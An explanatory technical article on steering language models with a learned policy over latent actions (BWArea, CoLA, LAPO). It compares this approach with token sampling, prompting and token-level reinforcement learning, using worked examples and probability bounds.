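# Controlling language model generation with a learned policy over latent actions, compared with token sampling and prompting

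## What does it mean to control a language model, and what counts as an action?

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. It writes by repeatedly choosing a next piece and adding it to the text. To get a particular kind of writing, people usually reword the request, which is called prompting, or train the network further, which changes its internal numbers, called weights. Latent-action control is a newer method in which a second network picks a hidden variable, the *latent action*, before each step of writing, and the language model takes that variable as an extra input.

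*BWArea Model* (2024) first described the design, using a system of one billion weights. In *Controlling Large Language Model with Latent Actions*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) then converted an existing model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and called the result CoLA. Both papers present the design as a way to make language models more controllable. Judging that claim requires some background on how ordinary models write and what could count as an "action" in writing.

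### Writing one token at a time

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

Take a request that Jia and colleagues put to CoLA: "Find the longest river in Africa." The model gives each of its 128,000 tokens a probability of coming first in the reply. Suppose "The" comes out. The program adds "The" to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, where "longest" now ranks high, and so on until a special end-of-text token comes up. Multiplying the probabilities from all the steps gives the probability of the whole text:

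p(x) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁:ₜ)

Here x₁:ₜ stands for the tokens up to position t. The formula is the chain rule of probability, which holds exactly for any distribution over texts. Models that generate text this way are *autoregressive*, meaning each output becomes part of the next input. An autoregressive model without latent actions is a *token-level model*.

A decoding rule uses the model's probabilities to choose each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same request gets the same reply. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, adjusts the draw by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results. Values below 1 shift probability towards the likelier tokens, and as T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Very high values make all tokens about equally likely.

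A known weakness of sampling is that a large vocabulary contains many bad tokens, each improbable but with a combined probability that is not negligible. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with a 3 per cent chance of an implausible token at each step. Over 500 tokens, at least one implausible token is almost certain, and all the text after it builds on it. A common remedy is top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most probable tokens.

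Temperature and top-k are crude controls. They make the reply about the river more or less predictable, but a user cannot use them to ask for a shorter reply or one that suits a child.

### Text as a series of decisions

To train a model toward a goal like that, researchers use methods from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The standard description of a task includes a *state* (the current situation), *actions* (the available choices), *transitions* (how an action changes the state) and a *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state.

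Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, describe the usual way to frame text generation as a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The transition appends that token deterministically. The reward is zero at every step until the end-of-text token, when the whole reply gets one score. The policy is the language model itself, which gives a probability for each possible next token.

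The score may come from a reward model, a network trained on human judgements to predict which replies people prefer. For some tasks, a program can compute the score, for instance by running tests on code. *Token-level reinforcement learning* then samples replies and adjusts the language model's weights to make the tokens of high-scoring replies more probable.

In its basic form, the method gives every token in a reply the same credit, as Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) point out in *Controllable AI*. If "The longest river in Africa is the Nile" gets a high score, "The" receives as much credit as "Nile", although only "Nile" answers the question. Assigning credit more precisely would require estimating how good each partial reply is likely to turn out, and Han and Hu note that such estimates are often hard to get.

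A second difficulty lies in the reward. A reward model is dependable only on text resembling what it learned from, and training may push the language model toward strange replies that happen to score well. Many recipes therefore charge the policy for moving away from where it started. They maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy in training and π_ref a reference policy, typically the model before reward training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is zero when they match. The number β sets the price of departure. Amo Alonso and Pavone liken this *KL penalty* to an anchor, and add that it limits drift without repairing a faulty reward.

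The penalty is optional. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) sets β to zero, which saves the memory and computation needed for a reference model. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) also sets β to zero and rewards success at the task.

### Splitting the choice in two

An action in this scheme need not be a token. Jia and colleagues argue that states and rewards for text are largely given, while actions and transitions remain open to design. They build on research into learning by observation. A video of a robot shows its movements but not the commands that caused them, so researchers have trained networks to infer substitutes for those commands. Text similarly records tokens but not whatever decisions led to them.

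In CoLA a latent action is one entry in a list of 64, the *codebook*. No person wrote the list or labelled its entries; it emerges in training, when an auxiliary network sees which token actually came next and infers an action that would help to predict it. Writing a token then takes two steps:

1. The *latent-action policy*, π(a | x₁:ₜ), gives each action a probability in light of the text so far, and the program draws one.
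2. The *language world model*, p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁:ₜ, a), gives each token a probability in light of the text so far and that action.

"World model" is a borrowed term as well. In reinforcement learning it means a component that predicts what will happen after an action, and here the world consists of text. Adding up over all the actions gives the probability of the next token:

p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁:ₜ) = Σₐ π(a | x₁:ₜ) · p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁:ₜ, a)

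This is a *mixture*, an average of several distributions weighted by the policy. Suppose, for illustration, that there are only two actions at the start of the river reply. Under the first, the world model gives "The" a probability of 0.9 and "It" 0.1. Under the second, it gives "As" 0.7 and "The" 0.3. A policy that picks the first action 80 per cent of the time produces "The" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, "As" with 0.14 and "It" with 0.08. If training then shifts the policy to pick the second action 90 per cent of the time, "As" rises to 0.63 and "The" falls to 0.36, but the world model does not change. The policy can only reweight the distributions that the world model assigns to the actions.

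CoLA departs from the formula by taking the world model's most probable token after sampling the action, so all the randomness comes from the policy. In the example, the first policy would produce "The" 80 per cent of the time and "As" 20 per cent, and would never produce "It".

The two kinds of system produce output of the same form, because summing over the latent actions leaves a single distribution over next tokens, and the text still grows one token at a time. They differ in which part training adjusts. When tokens are the actions, the language model is the policy, whereas with latent actions it is closer to the environment in which a policy acts. The two schemes compare as follows for Llama 3 and for CoLA as Jia and colleagues describe it.

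| | Token-level reinforcement learning | CoLA |
|---|---|---|
| State | Prompt and text so far | Prompt and text so far |
| Action | Next token, one of about 128,000 | Latent action, one of 64 |
| Transition | Append the token | World model turns the action into a token, then append it |
| Policy | The language model | A separate network |
| Reward training changes | The language model's weights | The policy's weights |
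| KL penalty compares | Token probabilities | Action probabilities |

At each step, CoLA chooses from about two thousand times fewer options than token sampling does. It still picks a new action for every token, so the number of steps stays the same. A 300-token reply takes 300 choices with one reward at the end, so assigning credit to each choice remains a problem.

The last row of the table matters when comparing experiments because a KL penalty of a given size does not mean the same thing in the two schemes. If the world model is fixed, changing the policy shifts the next-token probabilities by at most as much as it shifts the action probabilities, as measured by KL. The shift is often smaller because different actions may favour the same token.

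For harder tasks, such as mathematical reasoning, Jia and colleagues did change the world model, fine-tuning it on examples of the task before they trained the policy on rewards. *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (2026) applies the same split between world model and policy to a model that handles images, where the next token depends on the picture, the text so far and the action.

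### Reach and reliability

Much of this literature uses "controllable" loosely, as praise, but control theory, the engineering discipline behind autopilots and thermostats, offers a stricter standard. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) call an output *reachable* from a given starting text if some control input can steer the model to it. Their control input was a short string of tokens placed in front of the text. In tests of Falcon and Llama models on Wikipedia passages, a string of ten tokens or fewer could make the passage's true next token the model's top choice at least 97 per cent of the time. Strings of that length could do the same for the 75 tokens the model already ranked highest at least 85 per cent of the time. Four tokens or fewer were sometimes enough to make one of the least likely tokens the top choice.

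Prompts can therefore change a model's output a great deal, at least for one token. But Bhargava and colleagues found those prompts with an automated search aimed at a particular target token. Knowing that a working prompt exists does little to help a user find it or predict whether it will work on the next passage.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, therefore go beyond reachability and measure what share of the possible outputs a control can produce from nearly all starting points. They separately measure calibration, or how closely the output follows the request. In one experiment, they asked small models for a story with a formality between 0 and 1, scored the result with a classifier, and sent corrections over five turns. With five worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B both eventually covered the whole range, but Qwen3-4B followed the requests more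 closely, with a median error of 0.09. Without examples or corrections, even the 14-billion-weight Qwen model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for stories of random formality.

*Controllability* has two parts. Reach is the range of outputs a control can produce, and reliability is how consistently a given setting produces the wanted output. A latent-action system can have reach without reliability. For example, its 64 actions might change the text in very different ways, but if action 17 makes one reply more formal and the next only longer, a person could do little with it.

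A trained policy might still use the action well, because the policy takes the text so far into account and can learn where the action helps. "Setting the control" can therefore mean picking actions by hand or training the policy on a reward. Jia and colleagues mostly train the policy, and evidence that this works is not evidence that a person could control the model by picking actions by hand.

### Where the other methods act

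Suppose someone wants the answer about the river in words a six-year-old can follow. Each method of getting it intervenes at a different place.

*Prompting* changes the input text, for example by adding "Explain it to a six-year-old" to the request. *Token-level reinforcement learning* changes the language model's weights. After many examples in which simple wording is rewarded, the model becomes more likely to use it for this request, and possibly for others where it is unwanted.

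*Activation steering* changes the model's internal vectors while it runs. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, these vectors form a *residual stream*, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The operator adds a vector to this stream that pushes the model toward simple language, without changing the request or the weights. *Guided decoding* reweights the next-token probabilities with a second model or a score. For example, *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) keeps the language model fixed and reweights using an estimate of the reward that a partial reply will eventually earn, which might make "long" more likely relative to "extensive".

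A latent-action policy acts a step earlier than guided decoding, by choosing the action that shapes the next-token probabilities. After training on a reward for simple wording, it would more often pick actions for which the world model gives "long" a higher probability. The policy and the world model both still condition on the request as the user typed it, so a latent-action system can also accept the instruction about the six-year-old.

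## How are the latent actions and the policy learned?

Text is not labelled with latent actions, so a model has to infer them during training before a policy can learn to choose among them. The technique comes from research on video games, where the unlabelled actions are the player's button presses.

### Inferring actions from video

In *behaviour cloning*, a network learns to play a game by predicting what an expert did in each situation. It needs recordings of both the screen and the expert's button presses, but most videos on the web show only the screen. *Learning to Act without Actions* (Schmidt and Jiang, 2023) introduced latent action policies (LAPO), a method that works from the screen alone.

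LAPO trains two networks together. The *inverse dynamics model* takes the frames before and after a move and outputs a vector z, the latent action. The forward dynamics model takes the earlier frames and z, and predicts the later frame. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the prediction error

‖ôₜ₊₁ − oₜ₊₁‖²

where oₜ₊₁ is the real frame and ôₜ₊₁ the predicted one.

The networks could bring this error to zero by copying the whole later frame into z, but z would then reveal nothing about actions. Schmidt and Jiang therefore limit what z can carry through *vector quantisation*, which replaces it with the nearest vector from a codebook. Because z can hold so little, it reduces the error most when it holds only what the forward model cannot predict from the earlier frames. In a game where everything else is predictable, this information is the player's move.

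The inverse dynamics model then labels every step of the videos with a latent action, and a policy learns by behaviour cloning to predict those labels without access to the later frame. A game accepts only button presses, so a small network translates latent actions into button presses. This network can learn from a few labelled examples or from playing the game for rewards.

Schmidt and Jiang tested LAPO on the 16 games of Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically, using about 8 million frames of play by an expert program. After 4 million frames of practice, LAPO's policies matched the expert on average, while policies that learned from practice alone reached 44 per cent of the expert's performance. In games such as Maze and Miner, the latent actions fell into clusters that closely matched the buttons. The clusters were more fragmented in CoinRun and Ninja, which show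 only part of the level at a time, probably because the latent actions also had to encode information about scenery coming into view.

Later work examined when the inferred actions match the real ones. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) argues that they match when nothing irrelevant moves in the recording, and that otherwise training needs some real action labels. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) proves that a version of the LAPO objective with an added entropy term finds suitable actions under certain conditions.

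Text has no real actions to recover, and Jia and colleagues see no suitable way to label any. The latent action can encode anything about the next token that the preceding text does not determine, whether that is a decision about what to say or an arbitrary choice between "big" and "large". In LAPO, the forward model is no longer needed once the policy is playing the real game, but a language system keeps it as the language world model, which produces the text.

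### BWArea, the first language version

*BWArea Model* applies the same two stages to text. Its name refers to Broca's and Wernicke's areas, brain regions involved in producing and understanding language. The world model and the policy have 1.1 billion weights each, and the inverse dynamics model has 0.5 billion. The researchers trained all three from scratch on 30 billion tokens of web text and code.

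The inverse dynamics model takes the text up to and including the next token and outputs a vector, which the program replaces with the nearest of 64 codebook vectors. This codebook vector is the action. The world model takes the text so far and every action up to the current one, so the inverse dynamics model has to keep running during generation to infer the actions for tokens already in the text. The policy supplies the action for the next token, and the program samples that token from the world model's probabilities.

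The researchers also trained TinyLlama, a token-level model with 1.1 billion weights, on the same amount of text as BWArea. Before any reward training, the two models scored about the same on standard tests, but the similarity means little for models this small. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25 per cent, BWArea got 25.9 and TinyLlama 25.4.

The researchers then trained both systems on rewards for ten tasks. Three were text adventure games with two possible moves at each step, and seven were reasoning puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard collection.

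| Task | TinyLlama | BWArea |
|---|---|---|
| Custom (game, maximum 5) | 0 | 5 |
| Treasure Hunter (game, maximum 3) | 3 | 3 |
| Dragon (game, maximum 3) | 0 | 3 |
| Boolean Expressions | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Logical Deduction | 17.5% | 32.5% |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Reasoning about Colored Objects | 4.3% | 25.0% |
| Dyck Languages (closing brackets) | 0.0% | 12.5% |
| Object Counting | 0.8% | 8.1% |
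| Web of Lies | 43.8% | 37.5% |

The paper's main claim is that BWArea beat token-level models on 9 of 10 tasks, but that count includes a tie on Treasure Hunter, so BWArea was better on eight and worse on one. Several of TinyLlama's scores also look like the result of training that broke down. Boolean Expressions is a true-or-false task, so guessing would be right about half the time, yet TinyLlama got no answers right. In the games, a reply that is not one of the listed moves earns zero. The researchers adjusted TinyLlama's settings for the games, but the zero scores remained. BWArea also used 2.7 billion weights, compared with TinyLlama's 1.1 billion.

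In one further test, the researchers trained both BWArea and TinyLlama on a reward model for human preferences. BWArea's reward rose by 7.19 and TinyLlama's by 3.48, but GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred BWArea's replies only 51.28 per cent of the time. In another, they rewarded each system for getting a different model, Llama3-8B, to write that the sky is purple. BWArea found a message that worked, beginning "You mean I need you the sky is purple", while TinyLlama ended up producing a string of nonsense.

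*BWArea Model* also tests the effect of low-quality training data. The researchers randomly replaced 10 per cent of the tokens in a billion-token sample and continued training on the result. They report that BWArea's performance improved by 3 per cent while TinyLlama's fell by 1.3 per cent. Those figures match the average relative change across five benchmark scores, none of which moved by more than about 1.5 points. The comparison was also uneven, because only BWArea's world model trained on the corrupted text and its policy never learned from it. Some of the improvement may also come from more training, since nine-tenths of the extra tokens were clean.

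### What CoLA adds to Llama

BWArea had to learn both language and latent actions from scratch. CoLA instead adds three smaller networks to the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B.

| Part | Built from | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama-3.1-8B | Text | A vector for each token position |
| Inverse dynamics model | 4 transformer layers | Base model's vectors, including the next token's | One of 64 actions |
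| Merge module | 2 feed-forward blocks | Base model's vector for the current position, and the action's vector | A probability for each possible next token |
| Policy | 8 transformer layers | Base model's vectors up to the current position | A probability for each of the 64 actions |

The base model and the merge module together form the language world model. The inverse dynamics model has about 1 billion weights and the policy about 2 billion. CoLA uses the inverse dynamics model only for training, so the system that generates text has about 10 billion weights.

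The merge module concatenates the base model's vector with the action's codebook vector and passes the result through a feed-forward block, which returns a vector of the original size. A second block concatenates this output with the action's vector and processes it the same way. A final layer then turns the result into token probabilities.

Feed-forward blocks process each position separately, so an action chosen at one position has no direct effect on the prediction at any other. In BWArea, an action can directly affect later predictions because it enters halfway through the world model's 22 layers, and the remaining layers can pass information from one position to later ones.

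### Learning the 64 actions

Take the sentence "The Nile is long." and suppose training has reached "The Nile is". The numbers in this example are invented.

The base model turns "The Nile is" into a vector. The inverse dynamics model receives the vectors for "The Nile is long", including the correct next token, and scores each of the 64 actions. Suppose it selects action 23. The merge module combines the vector for "The Nile is" with the codebook vector for action 23 and gives "long" a probability of 0.4. The loss is −log 0.4, or about 0.92.

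To reduce this loss, training adjusts the merge module and the codebook so that "long" becomes more probable under action 23. It also adjusts the inverse dynamics model to favour actions under which "long" is probable. Over billions of tokens, action 23 comes to represent a group of continuations that includes "long".

Picking only the highest-scoring action prevents the inverse dynamics model from learning from gradients, which measure how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. A slight change in the scores usually leaves the same action with the highest score, so the gradient is zero.

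CoLA deals with this in two steps. The first, *Gumbel-Softmax*, adds random noise n to the scores l and converts them into 64 positive numbers that sum to 1:

gₖ = exp((lₖ + nₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((lⱼ + nⱼ)/τ)

The setting τ determines how close this comes to an all-or-nothing choice. The program picks the action with the largest g. Because of the noise, this isn't always the action with the highest score, so lower-scoring actions also get tried.

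The next step is the *straight-through gradient*. Let o be a list with a 1 for the chosen action and a 0 for the other 63. CoLA computes

ô = sg(o − g) + g

where sg, for "stop gradient", marks the part in brackets as a constant when the program calculates gradients. The values of g cancel out, so ô equals o and the merge module receives exactly one codebook vector. In the gradient calculation, only the final g counts, and g changes smoothly with the scores. The gradient is an approximation, because it treats the choice as a blend of actions that the merge module never received.

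The full loss for this stage is

L_action = L_predict + β · L_reg

L_predict = −Σₜ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁:ₜ, aₜ)

L_reg = average over t of Σₖ gₜ,ₖ log gₜ,ₖ

L_predict is the ordinary language modeling loss, except that the model also receives an action as input. L_reg is lowest when all 64 values of g are equal, so it encourages the inverse dynamics model to spread its choices across the actions. It is meant to prevent *codebook collapse*, in which training ends up using only a few actions. Jia and colleagues set β to 0.001, so this pressure is mild.

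Llama's weights stay fixed throughout this stage, which Jia and colleagues ran on 200 billion tokens of English and Chinese text, code and mathematics.

### Training the policy to imitate

When CoLA writes, the next token does not exist yet, so the inverse dynamics model has nothing to work from. The policy has to choose an action from the earlier text alone. It learns by behaviour cloning, with the inverse dynamics model's choices as the correct answers:

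L_clone = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | x₁:ₜ)

In the example, the policy receives "The Nile is" and should predict action 23. This prediction is uncertain because other texts continue with "the" or "in", and the inverse dynamics model may pick other actions for those words. The loss is lowest when the policy's probabilities match how often each action follows text like this. Jia and colleagues used 100 billion of the 200 billion tokens for this stage. The resulting policy imitates ordinary text and is not optimized for any other goal.

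On text kept out of training, the world model's average prediction loss was 0.45 when it had the inferred actions, compared with 1.77 for Llama. This does not make CoLA better at predicting text, because the inferred actions contain information about the answer. The mixture formula for CoLA's next-token probabilities implies that

−log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁:ₜ) ≤ −log π(aₜ | x₁:ₜ) − log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁:ₜ, aₜ)

because the probability of reaching a token through one action cannot exceed the total over all actions. The left side is the loss of the whole system, and the right side is the policy's loss plus the world model's.

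Jia and colleagues found that the whole system stays close to Llama, with a KL divergence of 0.09 between their next-token distributions. If the system predicts text about as well as Llama does, the policy's average loss must be at least 1.77 − 0.45 = 1.32, so most of the uncertainty about the next token has moved from the world model to the policy. This shift makes control possible, because choosing an action now determines part of what Llama would leave to a random draw.

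### Fine-tuning on instructions

Jia and colleagues fine-tune the world model on prompts paired with good replies before reward training on harder tasks, such as following preferences and acting over many turns. They call this *fine-tuning under action guidance* (FTA). It updates the base model's weights and keeps the merge module fixed, the reverse of the setup used to learn the actions.

The world model still needs an action for every token of the reply. FTA has two versions, which differ in where that action comes from:

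- **FTA-I** uses the inverse dynamics model, which has access to the correct next token. Fine-tuning changes the base model's vectors, so the policy then needs another round of behaviour cloning, this time on the replies only.
- **FTA-P** uses the policy, which has only the text so far. The policy needs no further cloning.

Suppose the request is "Find the longest river in Africa" and the training reply begins "The Nile". After "The", FTA-I gives the world model an action inferred from "Nile", which is a strong hint about the next word. Under FTA-P, the policy might supply an action that fits "longest" better, but the world model still has to learn to produce "Nile".

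FTA-P more closely matches how CoLA generates text, since no hint is available in either case. But it could weaken control if the world model learns to produce the right token regardless of the action it receives.

Jia and colleagues recommend FTA-I for varied data and FTA-P for narrow data such as mathematics. On narrow data, FTA-I's training loss fell far lower, which they took as a sign of overfitting to information about the next token. FTA-I also did much worse than FTA-P on a mathematics test.

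### Training on rewards and generating text

Most video-based systems rely mainly on behaviour cloning, according to *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026). LAPO can also use rewards, but it applies them to the policy that chooses real actions. *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* instead improves the latent-action policy directly, using recorded data. CoLA also applies rewards to latent actions, but it uses replies it has just generated.

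For each prompt, CoLA writes a reply and a reward model or a fixed rule scores it. A basic version of the update to the policy follows the gradient

(R − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | x₁:ₜ)

where R is the reply's score and b is a baseline, such as the average score of other replies to the same prompt. If a reply scores above the baseline, every action that produced it becomes more probable in the same context. Jia and colleagues recommend algorithms of this general kind, such as ReMax and GRPO, which do without a separate network for estimating the value of partial replies.

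The world model stays fixed during this stage. The KL penalty, where training includes one, is a sum over the 64 actions:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σₐ π(a | x₁:ₜ) · log [π(a | x₁:ₜ) / π_ref(a | x₁:ₜ)]

CoLA generates text in the same way during reward training and in ordinary use. Suppose it has written "The Nile is":

1. The base model turns the text into vectors.
2. The policy gives each of the 64 actions a probability, and the program draws one at random, say action 23.
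3. The merge module combines the current vector with the codebook vector for action 23 and gives each token a probability.
4. The program takes the most probable token, "long", adds it to the text and starts again.

If the program had drawn action 8, the most probable token might have been "the", and the sentence could have continued "the longest river in Africa". Training on a reward for short answers could make action 23 more likely at this point.

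The pseudocode in CoLA's appendix has the program "sample" the next token, but the main description and the formula for reward training both use the most probable one. This difference matters for anyone rebuilding the system.

### Each action governs one token

CoLA picks a new action for every token, and its world model does not receive earlier actions, so action 23 affects later text only through the word "long".

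The training gives the actions an equally short range. CoLA's general design allows the inverse dynamics model to take several future tokens, but Jia and colleagues used only one, so an action can capture only information available from the next token. If a writer decides at the start of a paragraph to end it with a joke, the decision may not show in the text until the last sentence, and the inverse dynamics model can't detect it before then.

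Schmidt and Jiang describe the same limitation in LAPO, where an action with a delayed effect appears in the labels only when the effect becomes visible. They suggest extending the networks to cover more time steps. The problem is fairly small in most games because some effect shows up immediately, but in writing, many decisions concern the tone, structure or conclusion of a whole passage.

Jia and colleagues chose a codebook partly because continuous latent actions tend to capture only the next step and miss the wider context. A codebook limits how much information an action can carry, but it cannot add information about later text that the inverse dynamics model never received.

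Any planning has to come from the policy, which takes the whole text so far as input. Training with a reward for the complete reply can lead it to choose actions that work together. Some tokens also shape what follows, as "However" does at the start of a sentence. But CoLA has no single action for "be brief" or "write for a child", so to keep a reply brief, the policy has to make suitable choices at every token.

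### Adding images

*Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* adapts CoLA to two Qwen2.5-VL models, which take both images and text and have 3 and 7 billion weights. The inverse dynamics model again has four transformer layers and the policy eight, and each action still controls one token. The codebook has 128 entries instead of 64, but this made no clear difference. With the smaller model, codebooks of 64, 128 and 256 entries gave average scores of 0.896, 0.893 and 0.897, where 1 means that an AI judge rated the replies as highly as reference replies.

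The larger change is in the training data. Learning useful actions takes varied examples, but text paired with images is scarce. The researchers collected 14 million images with about a billion tokens of text. Text without images is far more plentiful, but a system that learned its actions from text alone might pay too little attention to images.

The solution is a *cross-modal projector*, a small network that takes the base model's vector for a piece of text and estimates what the vector would be if a matching image came with it. It outputs a range of likely vectors, with a mean and a spread. A second projector goes from image and text back to text alone. Both first learn from the paired data, where the correct vectors are available.

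For text without images there is no correct answer to compare with, so the researchers add a *cycle consistency loss*. The first projector, P, adds the imagined image, the reverse projector, P′, removes it, and training penalises any difference between the result and the original vector e:

P′(P(e)) ≈ e

A projector could keep the cycle loss low by leaving the text vector unchanged, without adding any information about an image. Continuing to train on the paired data alongside the cycle loss discourages this.

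The researchers tested each addition by removing it from the smaller model. The full system scored 0.893 on average. The score fell to 0.865 without the text-only data, to 0.870 without the cycle loss and to 0.880 without the projector. A projector trained without the cycle loss therefore did slightly worse than no projector. These differences are small, given that the reported variation between evaluation runs was 0.012 to 0.023. Removing the text-only data had its clearest effect on role-playing tasks unlike those in training, where the score fell from 0.915 to 0.861, though scores on those tasks also varied most between runs.

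## What can a latent-action policy make the model say that token sampling cannot, and the reverse?

Token sampling can in principle produce any text a latent-action policy can, because an ordinary language model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability, however small. The methods differ in which texts they can make likely. With the language model's weights fixed, a latent-action policy can make some replies likely that no temperature setting can. Token-level training changes those weights and can make any reply likely, including some that a policy with 64 actions cannot.

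### Averages of 64 distributions

While the world model is frozen, training the policy can change only how it weights the 64 next-token distributions, one per action, and not the distributions themselves. The mixtures it can reach form the *convex hull* of the 64 distributions. For two distributions, the convex hull is the straight line between them, and for three it is a triangle.

An average cannot be larger than the largest number in it or smaller than the smallest, so every token has a ceiling and a floor:

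minₖ pₖ(x) ≤ p(x) ≤ maxₖ pₖ(x)

where pₖ(x) is the probability of token x under action k and p(x) is its probability in the mixture.

A vocabulary of three tokens and a codebook of two actions are enough to show the effect. The numbers are invented.

| After "The Nile is" | "long" | "about" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Policy that picks each action half the time | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

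If the policy picks action 1 with probability w, "about" has probability 0.3 − 0.1w, which lies between 0.2 and 0.3. Suppose the reward favours replies that give the river's length, such as "The Nile is about 6,650 km long". Even if the policy always picks action 2 here, "about" comes up only 30 per cent of the time. If the reward instead penalised "about", the policy could not reduce its probability below 20 per cent.

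The policy has much more influence over "the", whose probability it can move anywhere from 0 to 0.7. Starting from the even mixture in the last row, no temperature raises that probability above about 0.36. A lower temperature favours "long", which already ranks first, and a higher one makes the three tokens more equally likely. Unlike temperature, an action can change the ranking of the tokens.

These limits apply only if the program samples the token as well as the action. CoLA takes the most probable token, so action 1 always produces "long" and action 2 always produces "the". The policy therefore fully controls the choice between those two, but it can never produce "about", which ranks second under both actions. The table lists the highest probability that each method can give each token, or get arbitrarily close to.

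| Method | "long" | "about" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature alone, from the even mixture | 1 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Latent-action policy, tokens sampled | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Latent-action policy, most probable token taken | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Token-level training | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row needs a small qualification because Llama-3.1-8B computes the scores of all 128,000 tokens from a vector of 4,096 numbers, so it cannot set every probability independently in every context at once. But training can also change the layer that computes the scores, and for any one context, training can bring the probabilities as close as desired to any target.

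In robotics, where the idea of a latent-action policy originated, a latent variable can widen what a policy can do. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of a robot that should go left (−1) or right (+1) depending on a light it cannot detect. A policy that outputs a single bell curve has to cover both, and may centre on 0, which is never a good move. Adding a latent variable lets the policy put some probability near −1 and some near +1. A language model outputs a separate probability for every token, so it can already favour two unrelated tokens at once. A latent variable therefore doesn't widen the range of next-token distributions it can represent.

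### How much text stays within reach

When CoLA takes the most probable token for each action, at most 64 different tokens can come next, and fewer if two actions have the same top token. Over a 300-token reply, this still allows up to 64³⁰⁰ texts (a 542-digit number). The full vocabulary allows 128,000³⁰⁰ (1,533 digits), though nearly all of those texts are nonsense.

The limit matters when the token someone wants is not among the 64. Jia and colleagues measured the world model's loss with inferred actions on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens each and found it to be 0.45 *nats* (units of information based on natural logarithms). That corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.45, or about 0.64, for the token that came next in the text. This suggests that in ordinary text, some action usually makes the right token fairly likely.

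The average loss also gives a minimum for the share of tokens that a policy could have produced with a world model that always takes the top token. A token with a loss below 0.69 has a probability above one half, so it must be the top choice for its action. If the average loss is 0.45, at most 65 per cent of tokens can have a loss of 0.69 or more, so the policy could have produced at least 35 per cent of the tokens in those passages. The real share is probably much higher, since language model losses tend to be near zero for most tokens and large for a few.

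If each token had an independent 99 per cent chance of being within CoLA's reach, CoLA could reproduce only about 5 per cent of 300-token passages word for word. The missing tokens are likely to be those that the codebook gains little by distinguishing, such as an unusual surname or a particular number. These gaps would matter when quoting a document exactly, but less for a request that many wordings would satisfy.

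The limit also applies only to the next token after a given text. A policy that cannot produce "about" after "The Nile is" could pick "the" and then produce "about" a few words later, as in "the longest river in Africa, at about 6,650 km". A different prompt also changes the 64 distributions. Fine-tuning the world model changes them permanently, so some of what a fine-tuned CoLA can write comes from retraining the language model in the usual way.

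### How a penalty on actions limits the text

CoLA's KL penalty applies to the actions, which users never encounter. It still limits changes in the text as long as the world model is frozen, and the proof is short. Consider the probability of drawing action a and then token x. Before reward training it is π_ref(a) · p(x | a), and afterwards it is π(a) · p(x | a). The world model's factor is the same in both, so it cancels out of the ratio:

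log [π(a) p(x | a) / π_ref(a) p(x | a)] = log [π(a) / π_ref(a)]

KL divergence is the average of this logarithm under the new distribution. The divergence between the two sets of action-and-token pairs is therefore exactly the divergence between the two policies. Now drop the action from each pair and keep only the token. By a theorem called the *data processing inequality*, throwing away information cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. It follows that

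KL(p_new ‖ p_old) ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where p_old and p_new are the next-token distributions before and after training.

The Nile example confirms this. Suppose training moves the policy from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1). The change in the actions is

0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats

The token probabilities move from (0.4, 0.25, 0.35) to (0.72, 0.21, 0.07), and the change in the tokens is

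0.72 · ln(0.72/0.4) + 0.21 · ln(0.21/0.25) + 0.07 · ln(0.07/0.35) ≈ 0.27 nats

The missing 0.1 nats or so comes entirely from "about". The tokens "long" and "the" can each come from only one action, but "about" can come from either, so some of the change doesn't show in the text. If the program always takes the top token, "about" never appears, every token identifies its action, and the change in the text is the full 0.37 nats.

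*Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* derives the same bound for simulated walking bodies, in which an upper policy picks a latent variable and a lower policy turns it into movement. The general bound has a second term for changes in the lower policy, which is zero when that policy stays fixed. In CoLA, the world model corresponds to the lower policy. Fine-tuning it during reward training would bring back the second term, and a penalty on the actions alone would no longer limit the text.

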